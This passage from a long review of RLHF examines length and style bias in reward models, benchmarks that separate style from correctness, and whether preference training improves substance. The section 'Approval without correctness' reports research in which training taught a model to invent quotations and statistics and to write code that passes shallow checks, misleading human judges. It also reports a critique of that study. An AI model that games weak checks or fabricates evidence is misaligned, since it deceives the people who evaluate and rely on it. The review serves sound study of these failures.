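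Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. The researchers compared replies to the same prompt, holding the chatbot, the display order and the other measured features constant. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rise of 5.6 points on a 100-point scale. The equivalent rise was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings, while refusals and disclaimers went with a drop of 2.1 points.

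People also rated longer replies as more factual and informative. Their ratings of how factual a reply was had almost no link with the number of figures and names in it, a crude measure of its factual content. That looks like a bias toward length, but nobody checked the facts, and the median reply was only 57 words, short enough that an extra sentence often adds something a reader needs.

In the comments participants wrote after each conversation, Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed replies from 24% of participants and for shorter replies from 7%. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter replies every time would give length almost no weight.

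People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. On average, they did not reward the text features that the researchers had designed to measure that quality, but those features may have been poor measures of what people had in mind.

### Where length explains little

Length matters less in HH. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that the dataset's chosen texts averaged 956 characters and its rejected texts 940. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer was still the longer one in 58% of test pairs from a version of the same dataset. Always picking the longer answer would therefore beat chance but do much worse than the 23 features.

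Oprea and Bâra also gave a reward model explicit measurements alongside the text. With the text alone, the model ranked 72% of pairs the same way people had.

| Information added to the text | Pairs ranked as people chose |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Whether the answer refuses | 74% |
| Length | 75% |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 77% |
| Toxicity | 78% |
| All four | 83% |

A model that reads the text can already estimate its length, so the three-point gain understates the total influence of length. The 83% is also surprisingly high, because a much larger reward model reached only about 72% on the helpfulness part of the data. The order of the features is probably more reliable than the size of the gains.

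How much length matters therefore depends on the dataset. In PRISM, judges compare replies to one prompt from up to four different chatbots, and these can differ greatly in length, while most pairs in HH are nearly the same length. Even a strong preference for long answers would have little effect on a judge's choices between replies of similar length.

### What reward models add

The two answers in a pair usually differ in many ways, any of which could explain the judge's choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry fit lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference as an equally plausible reason. If knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical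 terms, a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model made each pair of answers by rewriting an original answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewriting the result without that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority choice for each pair with the choices of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

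Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and a choice was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but the difference in sign is more important, because it means that the reward models tended to choose responses with the exaggerated features while people, on average, slightly tended to reject them.

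The average combines very different results for different features. Reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of the pairs testing lists. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Reward models also favoured agreement with the user about as much as people did. The chatbot judges picked the version that agreed more with the user in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

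Some of these leanings were already in the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, judges had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

In the rewritten pairs, models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time. A reward model with perfectly calibrated weights could produce this rise from 65.5% without exaggerating the preference for lists. It always picks the answer with the higher score, so if two answers differ only in formatting, even a small bonus for lists decides the outcome. In the invented example, the reward model would choose the better style in every pair, although judges chose it in 70% of them.

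Jargon is better evidence of a fault, because people who saw it in isolation did not share the models' preference for it. In ordinary training pairs, jargon may accompany real expertise, and the reward model would then learn to partly reward the jargon itself. The disagreement between people and models may be smaller in normal use, though, because the rewrites were extreme. One example turns a plain remark about healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The rewrites were also judged by different people from those who had labelled the training data.

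### What more data and larger models change

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest test of whether scale reduces reliance on style. The team trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers there vote answers up or down, and in each pair the team treated the one with more net votes as preferred.

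Very early in training, a model's choices matched the votes on 82% of pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model quickly learned that longer answers usually win, then spent most of its training learning what distinguishes the exceptions. Its choices became less closely linked to length and formatting as the data grew, and the link was weaker in larger models.

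This is compatible with the invented example, where more labels change nothing. The voters' choices also correlated positively with style, and the models' correlation fell but stayed above the voters'. So scale reduced the models' extra reliance on style, but there is no evidence that it removed the part that came from the voters' own preference for style.

Larger training runs also made the models better at detecting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. But more training did not improve their results on collections of everyday preferences. Wang and colleagues suspected that the labels in these collections rewarded style that their models had learned to discount, so they recalculated the results, adjusting for length and formatting.

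The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose trained annotators follow written guidelines and whose quality is checked by comparing several annotators' labels. It made a large difference on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels. Careful labelling may therefore limit the influence of style, or HelpSteer2's pairs may simply differ less in style. The 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the Arena votes only with the adjustment. More training data still didn't help on these collections, so style explains only part of the problem.

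### Tests that separate style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can recognize a right answer written in a plain style, by varying the style of each answer separately from its correctness. It covers chat, safety, mathematics and programming. In most cases, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, so a reward model cannot succeed just by recognizing the style of a stronger model. Each answer comes in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and lists.

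One prompt asks about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

Each prompt has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons. A comparison is easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

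| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of nearly 40 models. Liu and colleagues point out that its 46.6% on the hard comparisons is worse than random guessing, but the model was not guessing. A model that judged by style alone, like the one in the invented example, would score close to zero on those comparisons. On the normal comparisons, where style gave no help, the Skywork model often identified the right answer.

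The three scores also give a rough estimate of how much style counted. As log-odds, they are 2.1, 1.1 and −0.1. Being right was therefore worth about 1.1 when the styles matched, and a style advantage added or removed a similar amount, so this model gave style about as much weight as correctness. These scores are averages across subjects that differed widely. On hard comparisons, the model's accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

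By contrast, SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used to score answers, did best when the right answer was the plainer one. So learning from preferences does not inevitably lead to a low score on these hard cases. These scores are from 2024, and newer reward models may do better.

Giving correctness its own score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. A reward model's accuracy on hard comparisons does seem to matter for training. Among four reward models, those with higher accuracy on hard chat comparisons produced policies whose test scores depended less on style.

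### Style control in rankings

The same idea can correct a ranking after people have voted. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which each has a strength $\theta$. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta \cdot z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B}{\text{style}_A + \text{style}_B}.$$

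Wang and colleagues describe four measures of style: the answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. Each measure has its own $z$, rescaled before fitting, and its own weight in $\beta$. The fit estimates these weights together with the chatbots' strengths. The adjusted ranking is meant to show how the chatbots would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting.

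Suppose chatbot A writes 300 tokens where B writes 100. Ignoring the rescaling, $z$ for length is $200/400 = 0.5$. If the weight on length is 1 and the two chatbots are equally strong, A will win 62% of the votes. An ordinary fit would rate A half a point stronger, while the adjusted fit would rate them equal. The adjusted fit can separate strength from length only if the difference in length varies across votes. If A's answers were always three times as long as its rivals', the data could not show whether A won because of length or quality.

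Controlling for answer length can change how models compare. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, then tested the selected answers on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers. Without length control, the scores closely followed answer length and were nearly the same for the 72-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter reward models, but with it the larger model was clearly ahead.

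On Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, the larger model was ahead with or without style control. The judge there is instructed to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers and to reason before choosing. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed only to choose the answer people would consider best. Better instructions may therefore remove some of the style bias that a statistical correction would otherwise have to remove.

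### Correcting the reward model

Improving a model through training requires a better reward, since adjusting a ranking has no effect on training. One simple correction subtracts a fixed amount per word from the reward. But Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to length only for short answers. For longer answers it levelled off and sometimes dipped slightly, so a per-word penalty large enough to correct short answers would be too large for long ones.

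FiMi-RM first trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then learns to match people's choices while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with that prediction. On test pairs from HH, accuracy fell when the chosen answer was longer, rose when it was shorter, and fell slightly overall.

If people partly chose by length, a reward model that ignores length will match fewer of their choices, even if it judges substance better. So a small dip in accuracy on the original labels doesn't show that the method did harm. But accuracy would also dip if the method had removed something useful, and those labels don't show which happened.

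The developer can also balance the training data by discarding pairs until the chosen answer has the better style exactly half the time. In the invented example, this removes 40% of the labels, all from pairs in which the judge chose the better style. The fitted weight on style then falls from 0.86 to 0.01, while the weight on substance stays at 0.24. The reward model now ranks every pair correctly by substance, up from half. Balancing HH by length would remove only 16% of the data, because the longer answer was chosen in 58% of pairs.

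Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples instead of removing them. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a particular bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The reward model was then trained on new pairs in which the biased answer was still the rejected one. Across the five features, the model's disagreement with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

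Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length, it fell by only 3.4. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not favoured lists or agreement more than people did, so the extra training made them favour both too little.

### When style carries substance

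All these corrections assume that the style adds nothing of value. Length is the hardest case because a complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one. In another invented example, judges ignore length and choose the better answer in 75% of pairs. The better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, because it covers more. The judges will still choose the longer answer in $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 60\%$ of pairs.

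If a reward model can recognize the better answer, fitting it to these labels correctly gives length a weight of zero. A developer who takes the 60% as a sign of bias and balances the data would change that weight to −0.41. The reward model would then penalize answers for being long, which none of the judges did. Keeping the reward uncorrelated with length carries the same risk, because good answers in this example are longer on average.

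The curve Zhao and colleagues found is what we would expect if both effects were present, since adding words to a very short answer often supplies missing information, while adding them to a long one more often supplies padding. But people's taste for thorough-looking answers could also level off and produce the same curve, so the curve alone doesn't establish that both effects are present.

Style-controlled tests have the same problem. In the chat part of RM-Bench, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones about 400. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones, so they leave out content as well as decoration. Some readers might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. This objection is much weaker for mathematics problems, where the mistake leads to the wrong result.

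People favoured lists even when responses were rewritten in a way meant to leave the content unchanged. A single weight for lists applies equally to a list that makes a recipe easier to follow and one that makes a weak argument look organized, so lowering that weight will help on some prompts and hurt on others.

Asking judges for their reasons would settle some of these questions. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people what a model had inferred from their choices and let them correct it. Their corrections improved the model's predictions of their later choices. But people don't always know what influenced them. In PRISM, the reasons participants gave reflected the qualities they perceived in a reply more than its measurable features. They also perceived longer replies as more informative. Someone who chooses a padded answer may honestly say she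 learned more from it, and only checking what the extra words contain would show whether she did.

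## Whether trained models improve in substance

A reward model that favours style can still train a policy that gives more accurate answers. Researchers can test for this by comparing answers of equal length, checking answers against a key, or measuring separate abilities before and after training. Such tests have found real gains, mostly where the judge or reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Where it couldn't, training sometimes made wrong answers more convincing.

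### How much of the gain is length

The best-known evidence that training mostly changes style comes from *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained Llama-7B, an early Meta model, on three datasets with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, StackExchange votes decided which of two technical answers counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer under instructions to be helpful and another under instructions to be unhelpful, and the first was labeled as preferred without a judge comparing them.

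The policy's answers got longer on all three datasets. To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the reward model's scores before and after training within each group. The gain at equal length is then

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right),$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number and $\bar{r}_b$ is the group's average score. On WebGPT the overall gain was 0.82 points and the gain at equal length was 0.02, so length accounted for 98% of the improvement.

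| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of the reward gain left at equal length | Win rate after ordinary training | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was three times as strong, answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were limited to 256 tokens, so they could not get much longer.

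These shares describe the reward model's scores, so they show what training optimized, not whether the answers became more useful. To test usefulness, the researchers used a panel of 12 simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, to compare each trained model with its starting point on 500 prompts. The table gives the resulting win rates.

### Training on length alone

The last column comes from a control experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

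$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. In comparisons by simulated judges, models trained on this reward won about as often as those trained on a real reward model, so by that measure the preference labels improved the policy no more than a length target did.

Two other results count against the explanation that the judges simply liked longer answers. When the researchers took eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length won 56% with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lengthened answers to 167 tokens but lowered the win rate to 53%.

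Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by describing more. A length reward may therefore have improved the content somewhat. But nobody checked the answers for accuracy, and the simulated judges have their own length biases.

Length also stopped helping beyond a certain point. When the researchers rescaled the rewards during WebGPT training, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. The extra length had raised the reward model's score, but the judges liked the two versions almost equally.

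Sample answers show changes in both substance and style. When asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained at length why the other options were wrong. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the trained model padded a short answer about muscle control with remarks on safety, comfort and medical conditions.

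### Gains without extra length

The study's strongest evidence that training can improve something besides length comes from Stack. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, the reward model matched the votes on only 61.9% of test pairs, down from 70%, but its scores no longer rose with length. The policy trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF. The judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF model's 257-token answers in 57% of comparisons.

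The same treatment failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 55.7%, so the original reward model had probably learned in large part to prefer longer answers. On RLCD, scores still rose strongly with length after balancing, and the resulting policy lost to the ordinary one.

These models were small, and many of the labels were poor. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the test under much better conditions. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, collected more than 40,000 human-labelled pairs, with three to five people judging each. The judges of science and programming answers had relevant degrees or work experience. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three reward models: one fitted to the English part of the data, one to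 the multilingual part, and one to an earlier dataset.

| Reward model | Arena Hard | WildBench | Characters per WildBench answer | Headings | Bold phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,790 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| Multilingual | 69.8 | 55.5 | 3,607 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Older | 80.7 | 58.9 | 4,154 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| English | 87.0 | 60.0 | 13,133 | 9.7 | 25.3 |

Training with the English reward model made answers on WildBench three and a half times as long, although the preferred answers in the reward model's training data were only 9 to 19% longer than the rejected ones. Better judges did not prevent the increase. Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning lets the policy keep exploiting a preference for longer answers, far beyond the lengths in the data.

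Yet most of the WildBench gain was possible without the extra length. The older reward model raised the score by 6.4 points, compared with the English model's 7.5, while making answers only 10% longer. The multilingual model raised both scores with slightly shorter answers, fewer list items and no increase in bold text. Its Arena Hard gain of 7.4 points is larger than the stated uncertainty, so it is unlikely to be chance.

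Both tests use AI judges, which may respond to tone or other features that nobody measured. The three reward models also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But it does make it unlikely that answers won simply by being longer.

One example shows why the extra text's value is hard to judge. When asked to write a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of typing music as letters, the model trained on the English labels added a guide to the notation, an explanation of its choices, a list of software and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that this would help a beginner and that anyone else can skip it. But the explanation wrongly describes the closing note as a whole note. Under the tune's settings it lasts four eighths, which is a half note, and the beginners who would benefit most from the guide are the least likely to notice the error.

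### Approval without correctness

More worryingly, training may make a model better at hiding its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks that have an answer key. For reading comprehension, they trained Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena, and another used one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, a check similar to the ones people had used in a pilot study.

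The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to mark the answers, with a bonus for marking correctly. Readers had three minutes with the story, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
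|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, people approved more answers in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the second reward model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the readers used all their time both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

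The model already invented evidence before training, but it did so clumsily, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Its arguments were more consistent after training. In one of them, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

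Programs written after training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so judges relied more on running their own tests. One such program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training passed 58.3%, but the judge could easily see its mistake.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward directly for correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, but the experiment left open whether ordinary human feedback would have the same effect.

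### What happened when the model could read the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this study and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the reward model was given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

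The policy was not much better off, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the shortened stories, it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable. A policy that got all the answerable questions right and guessed on the rest would have scored only about 57%. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

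Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also ran the new setup with the story missing again. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the gain depended on access to the story. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose as accuracy fell, didn't return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. This run doesn't support that claim, because changing the model or prompting was enough to remove the pattern even without the story.

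The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, because human judges often can't see everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this limit, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other ways to check an argument. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions for programming, but they did not retrain those models.

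The re-examination covers one of the three setups and doesn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained still stands, but it is now doubtful that this is the normal result of RLHF. The original study is better read as a test of feedback from judges who cannot check the answer. Labellers who mark a legal argument without reading the case, or code without running it, are in much the same position.

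The corrected run is good evidence of improvement in substance. People had voted for whichever chatbot answer they liked, on unrelated prompts, and training with a reward model fitted to those votes raised reading comprehension by 23 points, scored against an answer key. The votes probably taught the reward model to favour answers that fit the text in front of it, which pushed the policy to use a reading ability it already had, since they can't have taught it what happens in the stories. Chandna and colleagues themselves attribute the low starting score to too little fine-tuning beforehand.

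### Abilities before and after

Reading comprehension is only one ability, and a model can improve at one thing while getting worse at another. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, an openly released model with 13 billion parameters, on 14 preference datasets, some labeled by humans and others by AI judges. They tested factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following before and after training.

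The best datasets raised truthfulness and instruction following by about eight points, while factual knowledge stayed within about one point whatever the dataset. We would expect this if preference labels mainly change how a model uses what it knows. A model can become more truthful without learning any new facts if it stops repeating popular misconceptions. It is less certain that the gain in instruction following is one of substance, because the score combines automatic checks, such as whether an answer meets a word limit, with an AI judge's preferences.

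The best results came from AI labels, so the eight points are not a fair estimate of what human labels achieve. Human votes from Chatbot Arena improved reading comprehension in the corrected experiment, but training on them also made the model much less safe, presumably because voters liked answers that complied with harmful requests.

Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics, and that larger reward models raised some mathematics scores by up to five points but added little elsewhere. A plausible reason is that mathematical answers are clearly right or wrong, so a more capable reward model can judge them more accurately.

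InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, which is still one of the clearest results for human labels. Part of that gain may come from the example answers it learned to imitate before preference training.

Human labels have their most mixed record in coding. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the WildBench coding score rose from 51.7 to 54.7 with the multilingual reward model and to 62.0 with the English one. But an AI judge gave those scores, and the researchers had told their human judges to reward comments and good coding style as well as correctness. Comments and good style are useful in a program that someone has to maintain, but rewarding them may also explain why a reward model trained only on the coding labels did poorly on tests where correctness alone decided the better answer.

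Meta claimed larger benefits for its own models. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quotes the company's announcement that preference training greatly improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding. Meta explained that the model could sometimes produce the right chain of reasoning but did not have a way to select it, and that training on preference rankings taught it to do so. The passage gives no figures, but the mechanism is reasonable. GRPO similarly strengthens solutions that a model already finds some of the time.

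Alibaba's Qwen team, by contrast, reported that DPO raised human preference scores but lowered benchmark scores for some of its early models. Lambert suspects that this was mostly because of the data. He also points out that the developers of Olmo 3, a later open model, chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions that AI judges scored highest for chat. They had to choose because the two kinds of score don't always rise together.

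### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Meta's explanation is close to a more general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Their main evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

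*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of support for the hypothesis. Developers can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as it contains, and sometimes a well-designed prompt is enough without any training. Critics, including Lambert, answer that performance on many tasks keeps improving over long further training. They argue that if the model already had the abilities, its performance should stop improving after a little training.

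Much of this dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a quantity they call task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a program $P$ that can use a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

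A program that solves school mathematics problems at 90% accuracy without a language model would be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. With a pretrained model available, the program might need only a prompt, a few training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. The hypothesis then becomes that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple for a program that can use a pretrained model.

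Nobody can calculate the minimum program size, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. The researchers tested all three kinds of program on mathematics, translation and instruction following, using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs of at most 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, performed well on some tasks.

They also compared models at different stages. Pretrained models could reach strong performance, but getting all of it could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. So pretraining supplied the ability, and post-training made it far easier to use. Post-training here included more than preference labels, so the result doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

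Whether this counts as "superficial" is partly a matter of taste. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition makes the claim measurable, but they decline to set a threshold, so it doesn't settle how much a model has to learn before we call it new knowledge. A program of 151 kilobytes is tiny beside a model, but it has room for about 25,000 words of uncompressed English, enough for a fair amount of new material as well as a change of format.

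When human labels are right 55% of the time, each choice between answers carries at most 0.0072 bits, so 100,000 choices carry at most about 720 bits, or 90 bytes, roughly one short sentence of text. That could be enough to teach a model that can already recognise truth to prefer true answers, but not to teach it a body of chemistry. The answers can also contain new facts, and a model may learn from those, but in RLHF the policy writes its own answers, so their text comes from what it could already produce.

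### How style can change the answer

The hypothesis separates format from ability, but in a language model the two interact. The model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so an answer that opens differently may also reach a different conclusion.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of post-training that only restyles a model's output and adds it to the untrained model. The untrained model tended to answer directly and was sometimes wrong. With the added restyling, it worked through problems in numbered steps and was right more often. Most of the changed words organized the answer. For instance, opening with "To find" led the model to restate the goal before solving the problem, and "Therefore" led it to combine its findings.

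An answer that is correct because the model wrote out its steps still counts as better in substance under the rewriting test, since its conclusion would stay correct in any layout. A judge who rewards orderly working for its looks could therefore make a model more accurate by accident. This works only if the model uses the steps to reach its answer, rather than adding them to an answer it has already chosen, and a hurried judge may not be able to tell the difference. Rewards for format alone have produced similar accidental gains in mathematics.

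Training can also change more than surface features. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the hypothesis by intervening directly in models from different stages of training. The models' representation of a text survived post-training largely intact, as the hypothesis predicts, but post-training changed how the models used that representation when answering a question about the text. This change involved weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements, so it went well beyond output format.

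Post-training can also make a model worse at using the information it has. In some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less of the relevant information was available after post-training at the point where the model gives its answer. The paper cites related work by Heidari and colleagues in which most of the change in one such property came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so preference labels may have caused little of the decline.

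### Style as part of usefulness

Lambert objects to the phrase "just style" because well-run preference training does raise scores on widely used tests, and because people value style. Readers can gain from a bestselling history even if it retells what specialists already knew. Lambert attributes the popularity of Llama 3's chat models partly to their being more succinct and clever than others of the time, and argues that making a model more fun to use is valuable.

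If style is part of usefulness, a finding such as Singhal and colleagues' can't show that RLHF is worthless, because a model that learns to give people the fuller answers they wanted has become more useful.

But the argument works best when readers can tell whether an answer is any good. They can judge whether a model is fun or an explanation is clear, but they can't tell from the style whether a statistic is invented. Better arguments left Wen and colleagues' readers worse off. Style makes a false answer more harmful, even though it adds to the value of a true one. Lambert concedes part of this, noting that longer answers can seem more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. He also criticises models trained so hard for chat tests that their mathematics or coding suffered.

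### Which abilities changed

The table below groups the measured results by ability. The results come from different models, datasets and training methods, so each entry describes what happened in one setting. "Worse" also includes a decline in people's ability to spot a model's mistakes.

| Result | Ability | Study | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Keeping to the source text | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers that made things up fell from 41% to 21%, including the effect of imitating examples |
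| Improved | Reading comprehension, with the full story | Chandna and colleagues | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Improved | Truthfulness and instruction following | Ivison and colleagues | About 8 points with the best data, which had AI labels |
| Improved | Data analysis and mathematics, marked by an AI judge | Wang and colleagues | 48.2 to 50.8 with the multilingual reward model |
| Improved | Coding, marked by an AI judge | Wang and colleagues | 51.7 to 54.7 with the multilingual reward model |
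| Unchanged | Factual knowledge | Ivison and colleagues | Within about one point on every dataset |
| Unchanged | Reading comprehension, with most of the story missing | Wen and colleagues | Accuracy stayed near 50% while approval rose |
| Unchanged | Solving programming problems | Wen and colleagues | Correctness barely moved while approval rose by 14.3 points |
| Worse | Safety | Ivison and colleagues | Fell after training on Chatbot Arena votes |
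| Worse | Truthfulness of the smallest InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | Slightly below a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA |
| Worse | General benchmarks, early Qwen models | Qwen team, quoted by Lambert | Fell after DPO, with no figures given |
| Worse | People's ability to spot errors in code | Wen and colleagues | Judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% |

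## Feedback from users of deployed products

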